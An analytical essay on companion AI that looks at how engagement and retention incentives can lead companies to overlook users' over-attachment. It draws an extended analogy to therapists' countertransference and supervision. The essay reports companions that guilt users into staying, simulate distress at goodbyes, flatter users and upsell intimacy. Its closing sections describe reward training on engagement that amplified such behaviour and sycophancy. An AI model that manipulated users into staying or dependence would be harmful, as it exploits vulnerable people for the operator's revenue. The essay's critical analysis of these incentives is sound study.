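# Engagement Incentives as an Organizational Blind Spot in Companion AI

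## What is companion AI, and when is attachment to it excessive?

Companion AI is a conversational system that people use for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies build apps for that purpose alone, but some people form such a relationship with a general assistant like ChatGPT. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) gives two examples of tactics that make a user reluctant to leave a conversation. When a user says it is time to go, one companion replies, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Another replies with a stage direction in which its character grabs the user's wrist.

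A user who keeps talking to a companion AI for another ten minutes may be enjoying the conversation or may be unable to stop. The company usually gains either way, because it earns more when people come back often and stay long. The worry is that this financial interest distorts the company's judgment about what is good for the user, much as a therapist's need to be needed can distort the care they give.

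### The products and how they earn

Replika and Character.AI are the best-known dedicated apps in English. De Freitas puts Replika at 2.5 million users, Character.AI at 28 million active users, and the Chinese system XiaoIce at over 660 million. Their companions have names, personalities and some memory of earlier conversations.

Many people use general assistants for the same purpose. In May 2026, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University surveyed about 4,000 American adults who use the internet and found that 27% had significant social or emotional interactions with assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Of these users, 31% considered the chatbot a friend. The percentages are smaller when the questions are narrower. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 4% of American adults used chatbots for companionship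 and 10% for emotional support or advice.

Most companion apps are free at first and charge a subscription for features such as voice calls and image generation, according to *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), a commentary in Psychiatric Times. Some also sell individual extras, such as clothes for an avatar. ChatGPT has one free plan and three paid plans for individuals, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). It now carries advertising too, as Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*. Work requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests, but much of the remaining two-thirds is advice and other everyday help rather than companionship.

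Companies track how people use their products with a few standard measures. Engagement is how much people use the product, measured by minutes per session, messages sent, or daily active users (the number of different people who open it on a given day). Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time, and churn is the share who do not.

Suppose an app charges $10 a month and gains 1,000 new subscribers every month. With monthly retention of 80%, churn is 20%, and the subscriber base levels off at 5,000, when the 1,000 people who leave each month offset the 1,000 who join. If 2,000 of those subscribers open the app on a Tuesday, it has 2,000 daily active users that day. If retention rises to 90%, the base levels off at 10,000 and monthly income doubles from $50,000 to $100,000, with no increase in sign-ups.

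A company's source of income affects which measure matters most to it. A flat $10 subscription brings in the same amount whether a user chats for five minutes a day or five hours, though the heavier user costs more in computing. The company needs both to renew. Advertising rewards time and messages more directly, since each extra exchange is another chance to show an ad.

### Telling attachment from over-attachment

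Attachment is an ordinary human response. Psychologists first described it in infants and their caregivers, and they recognize it by four markers. De Freitas argues that users of companion apps show all four. They keep the companion close (proximity maintenance), and some leave the app open while they work. They grieve when it disappears or an update changes it (separation distress). They turn to it for comfort when upset (a safe haven), and it gives them the confidence to do other things (a secure base), though he considers the evidence for this last marker the weakest. Replika users in one survey felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships.

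Heavy use, which researchers measure in minutes, messages or days, is a poor guide to harm. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) cites research on video games in which intensely involved players fared better than lonely people who played casually. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky et al., 2025) repeats other scholars' caution that high engagement does no harm unless it brings distress or impairment.

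Over-attachment is attachment that does harm the user. Researchers look for it in several ways:

- Namvarpour and colleagues use six signs from the study of behavioral addiction. The activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience), serves to change mood, takes growing amounts of time to have the same effect (tolerance), causes distress when it stops (withdrawal), conflicts with the rest of life, and returns after attempts to quit (relapse).
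- Nguyen and colleagues look in chat logs for reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing, as when a user hands important decisions to the companion or puts it ahead of other people.
- Questionnaires ask users directly. One item that *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) takes from an existing dependence scale reads: "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots."

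That last item, distress at separation, is a symptom on a dependence scale, but in attachment theory it is a normal marker of any close bond. A person who misses a friend would agree with the same statement. Distress is therefore weak evidence of excessive attachment without information on whether the user has tried to cut down and failed, or is losing sleep, work or relationships.

Nguyen and colleagues count behavior linked to overreliance separately from harm. They analyzed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding pure role-play. At least one such behavior appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Observable harm appeared in 10.5% of the conversations. This suggests that most users who show such behavior are not visibly suffering from it. But a user who lost a night's sleep and never mentioned it in the chat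 would count as unharmed, and people who donate their logs may differ from those who keep them private.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before it began working with the MIT Media Lab in the fall of 2024, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. The collaboration produced two linked papers in 2025.

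In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to detect cues such as pet names, affection or requests for support. They compared "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on a given day, with randomly chosen voice users. They also surveyed both groups and received 4,076 responses. Emotional use was very uneven. Even among some 6,000 power users, most almost never triggered the classifiers, while a small number did so in more than half of their conversations. People who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often.

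In the second study, Fang and colleagues gave 2,539 people ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days; 981 finished. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

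On average, participants were slightly less lonely by the end but also socialized slightly less. Those who spent more time with the chatbot ended lonelier, socialized less, and scored higher on both problematic use and dependence, and dependence rose most steeply with time spent.

In the randomized part of the trial, people with the engaging voice used the chatbot longest, 6.16 minutes a day against 4.35 for text, but at equal time of use they scored lower on dependence than the text group. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint summary by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, states that the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. The engaging voice thus raised engagement without raising dependence, at least over four weeks. The comparison at equal time needs some care, because the voice itself affected how long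 people used the chatbot.

The better-known finding, that heavy use goes with poor outcomes, is correlational, because participants chose how long to chat beyond the daily minimum. Those who started with fewer social contacts tended to chat slightly longer. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting scores, which reduces this problem but cannot account for later events, such as a breakup in the second week that made someone both lonelier and keener to talk. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the small average changes in loneliness and socializing could reflect holidays or the season.

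The trial has other limits as evidence about companion apps. Participants used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, often on assigned topics. More than 70% had never used a dedicated companion app. Those who had used one scored higher on dependence at the end, though this too is a correlation. A smaller study of 168 ChatGPT users, *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (2026), found more dependence among people who are generally anxious in close relationships. OpenAI employees co-wrote both of the 2025 papers, and the company has a stake in their findings.

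### How many users are over-attached?

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". Platformer, a technology newsletter, noted that ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, which makes 0.15% about 1.2 million people.

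OpenAI warned that because the condition is so rare, small changes in method can change the estimate considerably, and that its detection system has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. The system also has no direct record of the user's life outside the chat. OpenAI defines the concerning pattern as exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, and most of that happens away from the screen. No newer figure from the company seems to be public, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, still relied on this one while describing the evidence on mental health effects as limited.

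More recent surveys report much larger numbers because they measure something milder. In the Elon survey, 38% of the people who used AI socially or emotionally agreed that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with it, and 11% agreed that they would rather talk to it than to friends or family. A person can agree with either statement and still have a good life. There is still no sound estimate of how many users of dedicated companion apps are over-attached, and the ChatGPT figure cannot be used as one because most people use ChatGPT for reasons other than companionship.

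### Teenagers, and the wish to look after the companion

The most detailed accounts of harm come from teenagers. For a study published at a 2026 conference, Namvarpour and colleagues read 318 posts on Reddit's Character.AI forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using Character.AI for creative play or support, and later described withdrawal, relapse, lost sleep, falling grades and strained relationships. Some stopped when they noticed the damage or when their offline lives improved. Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, after these posts were written.

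Namvarpour, Chang and Razi's larger study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (September 2026), drew 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. One user had a panic attack on waking to find the site down. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew the chatbot was not real. A third kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable, and the company counts that renewal as successful retention.

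Neither study can show how common such experiences are, because the researchers searched for words such as "addicted" and "attached" and so found people who were worried about their use. The larger study also relied on a model to infer people's ages.

De Freitas tries to explain the guilt in these posts. People have an urge to seek comfort when distressed, and a separate urge to comfort others who appear distressed. A companion that acts hurt at a goodbye draws on both, so the user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need. De Freitas calls this caregiving-system capture. Researchers have begun to measure the urge to give comfort. The questionnaire in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) covers guilt at neglecting the AI and the wish to comfort it.

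The account is still a theory. De Freitas derives two testable predictions from it but reports no experiment on either. The first is that guilt appeals should keep users engaged longer once they have become more attached. The second is that feeling responsible for the companion should help explain why some users withdraw from other people, even after accounting for the comfort they get from it.

### Relief from loneliness

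There is fairly good experimental evidence that companions have short-term benefits. De Freitas summarizes experiments he ran with colleagues, in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, journaling or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up from one session to the next. In a six-week study, students who used a wellness-oriented companion reported better well-being than students without one. In another study, 3% of Replika users reported that the app had helped keep them from suicide, though this rests on their own account.

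By contrast, Li and colleagues found in another experiment that daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer. De Freitas objects that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions. Even if the result holds, it is a reason to prefer a human peer when one is willing, and many lonely people turn to an AI companion because they have no such peer.

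These results are compatible with the trial at OpenAI and MIT, because a conversation can ease loneliness for an evening even if months of long conversations can crowd out other people. No study has yet followed users of a dedicated companion app for long enough, and compared them with people who don't use one, to tell how often that happens. De Freitas would keep the comforting features, such as constant availability and empathetic replies, and remove the simulated distress when a user tries to leave.

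## Can a company have a practitioner's need to be needed?

The word countertransference goes back to Sigmund Freud, who used it in 1910 for an analyst's unconscious reactions to a patient. He thought patients direct feelings at the analyst that belong to someone else in their lives, such as a parent, and that the analyst's own unresolved conflicts shape the response. Clinicians now use the term more broadly, for a therapist's emotional reactions to a client, including those that come from the therapist's own needs. Most have also given up Freud's view that it always does damage. *Countertransference Behavior and Alliance Quality as a Function of Therapist Self-Insight* (Dadlani, 2010) describes a rough consensus that such feelings are unavoidable and sometimes useful. Peter Allen, a counselor, told the American Counseling Association's magazine that he grew annoyed with a client who asked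 him questions and left no room for answers. The annoyance led him to ask whether the client came from a family where it was hard to get a word in.

Trouble starts when a therapist acts on a feeling without recognizing it. Some therapists turn cold or critical, which is fairly easy to spot, but countertransference can also look like kindness. A questionnaire that Friedman and Gelso developed in 2000 covers both, and the kind behaviors it lists include too much reassurance, too much advice and befriending the client. In Dadlani's summary, they concluded that warm and cold behavior both serve to meet the therapist's need and draw attention away from what the client is going through.

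The need to be needed is a practitioner's wish for the client's dependence, and it can make prolonging the relationship look like good care. In *Relational Needs of the Therapist*, Stewart (2010), a practicing therapist, describes wanting to feel secure and significant and to make an impact. Stewart used to feel abandoned when clients cancelled or quit early. One client told Stewart that only their mother's death would affect them more than Stewart's. Stewart welcomed this as a sign of good work but also found it "a bit sad". A client who had been helped a great deal might say this, but so might one who had become too dependent, and a therapist who badly wants to matter will tend to overlook the second possibility.

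### A client who is ready to leave

Suppose Ana began therapy fourteen months ago because of panic attacks at work. She has had none for five months, is working full-time again, and mentions that she may stop therapy at the end of the month. Her therapist, David, points out that the anniversary of her father's death is three weeks away and suggests staying until then. The day passes quietly. Then Ana applies for a promotion, and David thinks she should have support in case she doesn't get it. She gets it. When she cancels a session because she is busy, he asks whether she is avoiding something, and they spend the next two months discussing that question.

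A good therapist might give any one of David's reasons. Anniversaries do bring setbacks, and some clients do quit to escape a painful subject. The pattern appears only across the whole series. Every event in Ana's life, good or bad, has become a reason to continue, and it is hard to think of one David would accept as a reason to stop. David is recently divorced, enjoys Ana's session more than any other in his week, and has two empty slots in his schedule, though he isn't thinking about any of this when he makes his suggestions.

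The American Board of Professional Psychology's *Time to Say Goodbye* (2025) lists three questions for such cases. Has the client reached the goals they can reasonably expect to reach? Would continuing do much to protect those gains, or would ending put them at risk? Does continuing involve any harm or exploitation, including financial exploitation? Ana has reached her goals, and she probably doesn't need to continue in order to keep her gains. The answer to the third question is yes, because she is paying $150 a week for a service she no longer needs.

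The American Board of Professional Psychology considers it ethical for clients to continue therapy indefinitely as part of their wellness routine if therapist and client both feel that the client benefits. It recommends periodic reviews to avoid reinforcing dependence. The condition that both feel the client benefits would not be enough to identify the problem with David, because he feels that Ana benefits, and Ana, who likes him and trusts his judgment, would probably agree. Another of the board's warnings fits him better. It says that long-term clients are often easy and enjoyable to work with, so therapists should ask whether they benefit from the treatment more than the client does.

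### What reflection misses and supervision adds

David could ask himself that question and still get the wrong answer. Some evidence suggests that therapists find warm countertransference especially hard to notice in themselves. Dadlani describes a study in which Ligero and Gelso (2002) asked 50 trainee therapists and their supervisors to rate the trainee's working relationship with one patient. When trainees had been cold or critical, both they and their supervisors tended to rate the relationship as weaker, but when trainees had been over-supportive, only the supervisors did. One flaw is that the supervisors also rated the trainees' behavior, so a supervisor with a low opinion of a trainee might have marked down both the behavior and the relationship.

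Knowing the facts of a case doesn't protect a practitioner much either. McWilliams (2021), in *Psychoanalytic Supervision*, recalls a student whose patient had tormented her younger siblings without remorse and sold drugs to friends who were now addicted. The student knew all this and still felt that in other circumstances they could have been close friends or lovers. Individual and group supervision together helped him greatly.

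Therapists can check themselves. Allen and Debra Chatman-Finley, another counselor in the American Counseling Association's article, ask themselves whether they would do the same thing with a different client. If David would happily say goodbye to a duller client with Ana's record, his reasons for keeping her are suspect. But the check only helps if he thinks to use it. According to the same article, counselors often keep quiet about countertransference because they are unaware of it or fear looking incompetent. A therapist who enjoys a client has even less reason to raise it, since nothing seems wrong.

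Clinical supervision is the regular review of a practitioner's cases by another qualified professional. Its first advantage is access to the case. McWilliams asks therapists how long they have been seeing the patient, what problem the patient came with, and how they feel in the patient's company. David would have to answer that Ana came because of panic attacks and has not had one for five months. Some supervisors also watch recordings of sessions. Graduate programs generally require students to discuss every patient regularly, even when the work seems to be going well. This matters because David would never pick Ana as a problem case.

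A supervisor also has no personal stake in whether Ana stays. Chatman-Finley, who believes strongly in education, once had a client who was not interested in college. She kept steering her questions toward it and thought she was being supportive. When the client stopped coming, Chatman-Finley assumed the client was not ready to do the work. Her supervisor asked what she had been focusing on and what had happened just before the client left, and she realized her own beliefs had got in the way. A supervisor who owned David's practice and took a share of Ana's fees would be in a worse position to ask such questions.

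The supervisor also needs authority to intervene. A trainee's supervisor can usually insist on a plan for ending the therapy, and the supervision guidelines that the American Psychological Association (APA) approved in August 2025 are for supervising students. After training, supervision often becomes looser. Stewart recommends regular supervision throughout a career, but McWilliams mentions therapists who, after bad experiences in training, are glad to work unsupervised or with a consultant they picked themselves. If a consultant David picked advises him to let Ana go, he can ignore the advice or find another consultant.

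### The professional rules

Standard 3.06 of the APA's ethics code, in the version effective since January 2017, bars psychologists from taking on a professional role when a financial, personal or other interest "could reasonably be expected to" impair their objectivity or expose the client to harm or exploitation. A conflict of interest therefore depends on the psychologist's position, and nobody has to show that the interest changed a decision. The same reasoning underlies the argument that companion companies should owe their users a fiduciary duty of loyalty.

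A complete ban on conflicts of interest would put most private therapists out of work, since anyone who charges by the session earns more when clients stay. The code allows this financial interest but limits how therapists can act on it. Standard 3.08 forbids psychologists from exploiting their clients. Standard 10.10 requires them to end therapy when it becomes reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit, or is being harmed by it. Ana meets the first condition, although David could argue about how clear that is.

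Standard 2.06 would be less useful to her. Psychologists who become aware of a personal problem that may interfere with their work must take steps such as getting professional advice, and must decide whether to limit or stop the work. David isn't aware of his problem, so this duty hasn't started for him. The wording of all these standards may change, because a revision of the code was still under way in August 2026, according to APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, a program for its annual convention.

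### How good is the evidence?

In 2018 Hayes and colleagues published three meta-analyses of research on countertransference. In the first (14 studies, 973 participants), countertransference reactions were associated with slightly worse results for clients, with a correlation of −0.16. In the second, therapists with more of the qualities that help manage these reactions had fewer reactions (−0.27). In the third, successful management was associated with better results (0.39), but this estimate came from only nine studies with 392 participants, and its plausible range was 0.17 to 0.60.

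Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is less than 3% for countertransference reactions and about 15% for managing them. Even the larger figure does not show that learning to manage countertransference helps clients, because therapists who do it well may be better therapists in general. The measures make this hard to rule out. Dadlani reports a criticism that an early questionnaire on managing countertransference recorded general traits, such as not being troubled by anxiety, instead of how the therapist behaved with clients.

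The evidence on supervision is weaker still. *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (2025) reviews 32 studies and pools the results of 13 controlled ones. Patients' symptoms improved slightly more when their therapists received the supervision being tested, by 0.24 standard deviations, but the confidence interval reached zero, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. Some of the trials compared two kinds of supervision, which would hide any benefit they share. Supervision had large effects on therapists' skills and on their working relationship with patients when compared with no supervision, but these results come from only three and four comparisons, respectively.

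The American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy's *Outcomes Framework for Supervision* cites a large study by Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016) in which supervisors accounted for less than 1% of the variation in client outcomes. A replication in 2020 found the same. These studies suggest that which supervisor a therapist has makes little difference to clients, but they don't show whether having a supervisor is better than having none.

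According to the 2025 review, studies rarely reported how long therapy lasted, so there is no good evidence on what would matter most to Ana, whether supervised therapists let their clients go sooner. A proposal for an equivalent of supervision at companion companies would therefore rest on a sensible practice that has never been properly tested on this problem.

### The four premises, applied to a company

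David has an interest in Ana's dependence and some power over the relationship. He sincerely believes that he is helping, and he is badly placed to notice that he isn't. The comparison with a companion AI company holds only as far as the company resembles him in these four ways.

The interest is, if anything, stronger in a company. If David had a waiting list, he would lose nothing when Ana left, because someone else would take the hour. A companion app can add a new user without losing an old one, so it loses income whenever a paying user leaves. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, describe an engagement–wellbeing paradox, in which a company can profit from prolonging the loneliness it offers to relieve. They cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about $0.03 per hour of use from subscriptions, and that social-media-style advertising could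 raise this fivefold. At those rates, a user who chats for two hours a day brings in $1.80 a month now and would bring in $9 with advertising. Muldoon and Parke accept that a service people value can be good for both the company and its users, and dependence is only one way for a company to win renewals.

A company also has more power over the relationship in some respects. Muldoon and Parke point out that developers can change a companion's personality, appearance or paid features without asking its users. When Luka, the company behind Replika, briefly removed erotic role-play in early 2023, some users were so distraught that moderators of Reddit forums about the app felt they needed to post suicide-prevention information. David could not do anything like this to thousands of people at once. But he can tell Ana that her wish to leave is a symptom, and she may believe him because he is the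 expert. A companion app has no such professional standing, and its user can close it without giving a reason.

Sincere belief is harder to establish. Replika has marketed itself as "the AI companion who cares", but a slogan is poor evidence of what the staff think. People who build companions do have grounds for believing that their products help, since experiments have found short-term relief from loneliness. Some may hold this belief the way David holds his, as a reason not to look further. Others regard the product as entertainment and don't claim to be treating anyone.

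That last attitude is a reminder that therapy and companionship have different purposes. Therapy has goals, so it makes sense to decide that Ana has reached hers and that David should let her go. Friendship has no point at which it is complete, and a friend who is still around after ten years has done nothing wrong. The duty to end therapy therefore does not apply unchanged to companion AI. The periodic review that the American Board of Professional Psychology recommends for clients who never plan to stop fits better, because the reviewer can ask whether a person is still better off continuing without deciding when companionship is complete.

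The comparison is weakest on self-detection. David misses his motive because part of it lies outside his awareness. A company has no unconscious, and nobody needs a supervisor's help to discover its motive, because it usually states openly that it wants to keep its subscribers, such as through a retention target in a quarterly plan or a chart of daily active users on an office screen.

But a company can be fully aware of its interest and still not know about the harm. A support worker may read emails from a user who can't bear to cancel and never speak to the analyst who reports on retention, and perhaps neither has the job of asking how the user is sleeping. This is an organizational blind spot, a harm that a company fails to see or weigh because of its interests, its measurements or its division of work. It is probably easier to fix than David's, because a company can quickly start measuring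 something new.

A company's staff also disagree with one another. David may have mixed feelings about Ana, but he alone decides what to do. In a company, an employee can see a problem, write it down and lose the argument. Similarly, OpenAI launched a ChatGPT update in 2025 that had felt slightly off to some of its testers. In such cases, it is more useful to ask who made the decision, what that person had read, and what they stood to gain than whether the company lacked insight, because someone there had it. An internal safety team may have as much access to the case as a supervisor would, but the same company pays its salaries, and executives can often overrule it.

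### A hospital chain with an interest in longer stays

In some human cases the institution, rather than the individual practitioner, had an interest in keeping people in care. Universal Health Services (UHS) owns and manages nearly 200 psychiatric hospitals and residential treatment facilities in the United States. In July 2020 it agreed to pay $117 million to settle claims that it had billed public health programs for inpatient care that patients did not need. According to the Department of Justice's *Universal Health Services, Inc. And Related Entities To Pay $122 Million*, the government alleged that between 2006 and 2018 UHS facilities admitted people who did not need inpatient treatment, failed to discharge others once they no longer needed it, and billed for excessive stays. The rest of the $122 million came from one UHS facility, which allegedly offered free or discounted transport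 to attract patients. The settlements resolved allegations only, with no finding of liability.

If the allegations were true, an excellent supervisor might have noticed that a psychiatrist on one of those wards was too fond of a patient and slow to plan a discharge. But the government also alleged understaffing, inadequate training and supervision, and poor discharge planning across facilities. A supervisor who meets one psychiatrist for an hour a week cannot set a staffing budget or change how a hospital bills. Patients could have stayed too long even if no psychiatrist there had wanted to be depended on.

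The ethics code has the same limit. Under standard 1.03, a psychologist whose employer's demands conflict with the code must clarify the conflict, state their commitment to the code, and take reasonable steps to resolve the conflict. APA can't enforce the code against the employer, which can leave its demands unchanged.

In the UHS case the pressure came from outside. The settlement resolved 18 lawsuits by whistleblowers, whom US law allows to sue on the government's behalf and receive part of the money, in this case about $15.9 million. UHS also entered into a five-year agreement with the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, who was to choose an independent monitor to assess how well the company protected its patients. Separate reviewers were to check its insurance claims every year.

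A similar case against a companion company would be much harder to bring. The US government argued that the stays were not medically necessary, which an investigator can assess by comparing a patient's condition with the care billed. Nobody has defined a necessary amount of companionship, and the user usually pays for it.

### Not seeing the harm, discounting it or accepting it

When a company keeps a feature that harms some of its users, the people who made the decision may not have known about the harm, may have known and given it too little weight, or may have decided that the feature's benefits justified it. Suppose, for example, that a company tests a version of its companion that tells users it has missed them. After a month, retention is three percentage points higher, and emails from users who say they can't stop have risen from 20 a week to 60. The company releases the new version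 to everyone.

The managers who approved the release may have looked at retention and satisfaction scores and never seen the emails, because nobody thought to ask the support team. Test reports with no measure of harm would be evidence for this, as would a quick change of course once the managers saw the emails. In that case, better information is a good remedy. The company could measure distress and failed attempts to cut down on use, and make sure the results reach whoever approves a release.

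Or the managers saw the emails and explained them away, reasoning that sixty is a tiny number in a million users and that those people were probably lonely to begin with. Both points may be correct. But the managers are applying a double standard if they accepted the gain in retention after a month but want a year-long controlled trial before they will believe in the harm. Max Bazerman and Ann Tenbrunsel, who study business ethics, use the term motivated blindness for people's tendency to overlook bad conduct when it is in their interest not to notice it. One of their examples is the auditor who depends for fees on the company being audited, and such an auditor may be perfectly sincere.

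These managers can explain away 600 emails as easily as 60, so more data will not help them much. Giving the decision to people whose pay does not depend on retention would help more, as would deciding before the test how much harm would stop a release. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether managers are discounting evidence of harm or are unaware of it, because people who suspect the figures would be bad may avoid collecting them.

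The last possibility is that the managers believed the emails, estimated the harm and went ahead because they valued the extra revenue more. A memo weighing the revenue against the harm would be strong evidence of this, and so would an instruction to stop counting complaints. Telling the managers about the harm would not help, because they already know. Fines or damages have to make the decision more expensive, or the law has to forbid the feature. Accepting a known harm is not always sinister, since a company might judge that comfort for many lonely people outweighs distress for a few, and regulators make similar judgments about medicines. But the company has a conflict of interest, which is a good reason for someone else to make that judgment.

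The right explanation can differ between people in the same company and can change over time. For example, after a researcher presents the emails at a meeting, the people who attended can no longer claim ignorance.

Muldoon and Parke argue that dependence can be a product of design, and focus less on what anyone at the company knew. Developers make companions that flatter, agree and simulate vulnerability, then sell more intimate features to users who have grown attached. In one of their examples, a companion sent a user a voice message that they had to pay to hear, with a note saying it felt "a bit intimate" to send one. They also criticize Luka for aiming its marketing at lonely men and people who had experienced childhood trauma. On this view, "blind spot" is too generous a term, because the product works as designed.

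The examples in Muldoon and Parke's *Cruel companionship* are better evidence that companies deliberately sell to vulnerable people than that they deliberately make people dependent. The paper is theoretical and draws on advertisements, user reports and earlier research, not on internal plans that would show what designers intended. It treats users' grief over changes to their companions as a sign that the strategy is effective, but people also grieve when a favorite café closes, even though nobody designed it to make them dependent. The paper leaves out general assistants such as ChatGPT because the financial incentives there are "markedly different", but that difference has narrowed now that ChatGPT carries advertising.

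Their argument doesn't require a designer who wants dependence, though, since they blame financial incentives and human psychology more than any individual. A therapist's neediness is often clumsy. In 1996, Hill and colleagues interviewed eight therapists about impasses that had ended a therapy, and found that when clients left early, the therapists had frequently felt drawn in to rescue them. By contrast, a company that tests many versions of a companion would see which ones drove users away and drop them. If it keeps whichever version users stay with longest, it may end up with one that makes some of them dependent, even though nobody on the staff intended this.

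## How does a retention target change what a companion says?

A retention target is a goal such as raising next-day retention from 40% to 42% by the end of the quarter. A language model can't act on that goal, so staff need something they can change, such as the model's training, its instructions or the app around it, and a way to find out which changes bring users back.

A retention target can change what a companion says in four main ways. The company can reward the model for replies that users react to warmly, train it on whatever keeps people talking, add features such as memory and notifications, or test several versions on live users and keep the one with the best retention figures. Any of these can produce a companion that pleads, sulks or tries to make users feel guilty when they want to leave, even if nobody at the company asked for that behavior.

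### Rewarding the replies users like

A language model given the same message ten times will usually write ten slightly different replies. In training with a reward signal, each reply gets a score, and the model is adjusted so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The scores have traditionally come from paid raters. Since raters can't read millions of replies, companies train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies the raters would prefer.

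In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta trained its assistant on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. They chose hearts partly because hearts predicted retention. New users who hearted a 10-percentage-point larger share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

Researchers built a reward model that predicted heart reactions and trained three versions of the assistant, changing only the weight given to this prediction (0, 0.1 or 0.3) and keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts than the 0 version, and the 0.3 version received 28% more. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

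The most heavily weighted version also began saying goodbye for no reason. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages with "bye" in them had been twice as likely to earn one. Meta had chosen hearts as a reward because they correlated with retention, but training on them produced a chatbot that pushed users to end the conversation. Rewarding a model for a score can teach it to cling to users or to send them away, and staff may not predict which. OpenAI also partly blamed its overly flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 on giving too much weight to short-term reactions.

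### Training on engagement itself

Hearts are only a stand-in for engagement. Chai Research, which runs an app of chatbot friends and fictional characters, was using engagement directly by 2023. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with a version of GPT-J, a tiny model by today's standards, that had extra training on novels. They automatically labeled millions of past replies as engaging if the user kept chatting afterwards, and as unengaging if the conversation ended there. They then trained a reward model to predict the label. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted engagement.

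The best reward models lengthened conversations by up to 70%. A 30-day test on new users also measured retention. A reward model that predicted whether the user would continue the conversation made conversations 23.6% longer and raised day-30 retention by 12.1%, compared with no reward model. One that predicted whether the user would accept a reply without requesting another made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%. Combining the two raised retention by 30.3%.

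People usually ask for another reply because the first one was bad, so better writing probably produced much of the gain in retention. Irvine and colleagues' results are good evidence that a company can keep more users by selecting replies for engagement. The results don't show whether those users were worse off, because the study reported nothing on distress, lost sleep or dependence.

Choosing the best of four drafts can change a chatbot's character even if the model that writes them stays the same. Suppose one draft in ten contains a plea to stay, and drafts with pleas always score highest. The chance that at least one of four drafts contains a plea is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, so users would see pleas more than three times as often as they would if the model wrote only one draft.

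Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. Their main interest is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, but the result holds for any behavior that one can score. When an app picks the best of N drafts, the frequency of a behavior changes by

N × Cov(g, Uᴺ⁻¹)

where g is 1 if a reply shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't, and U is the reply's rank by reward among everything the model might have written, from 0 to 1. The covariance, Cov, is positive when replies with the behavior tend to rank high. For light training that changes the model itself, the formula is approximately β × Cov(g, r), where r is the reward and β the strength of the training. If pleas score no better than other replies, they don't spread, and if they score worse, they become rarer. What the staff intended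 doesn't come into it.

Meta has since optimized for engagement on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Raters ranked replies by how engaging they were, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Another model predicted whether the user would write again within ten minutes, and Meta used its predictions to help choose training examples. Unlike Chai's method, this training changed the chat model itself. In week-long tests on real users, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them.

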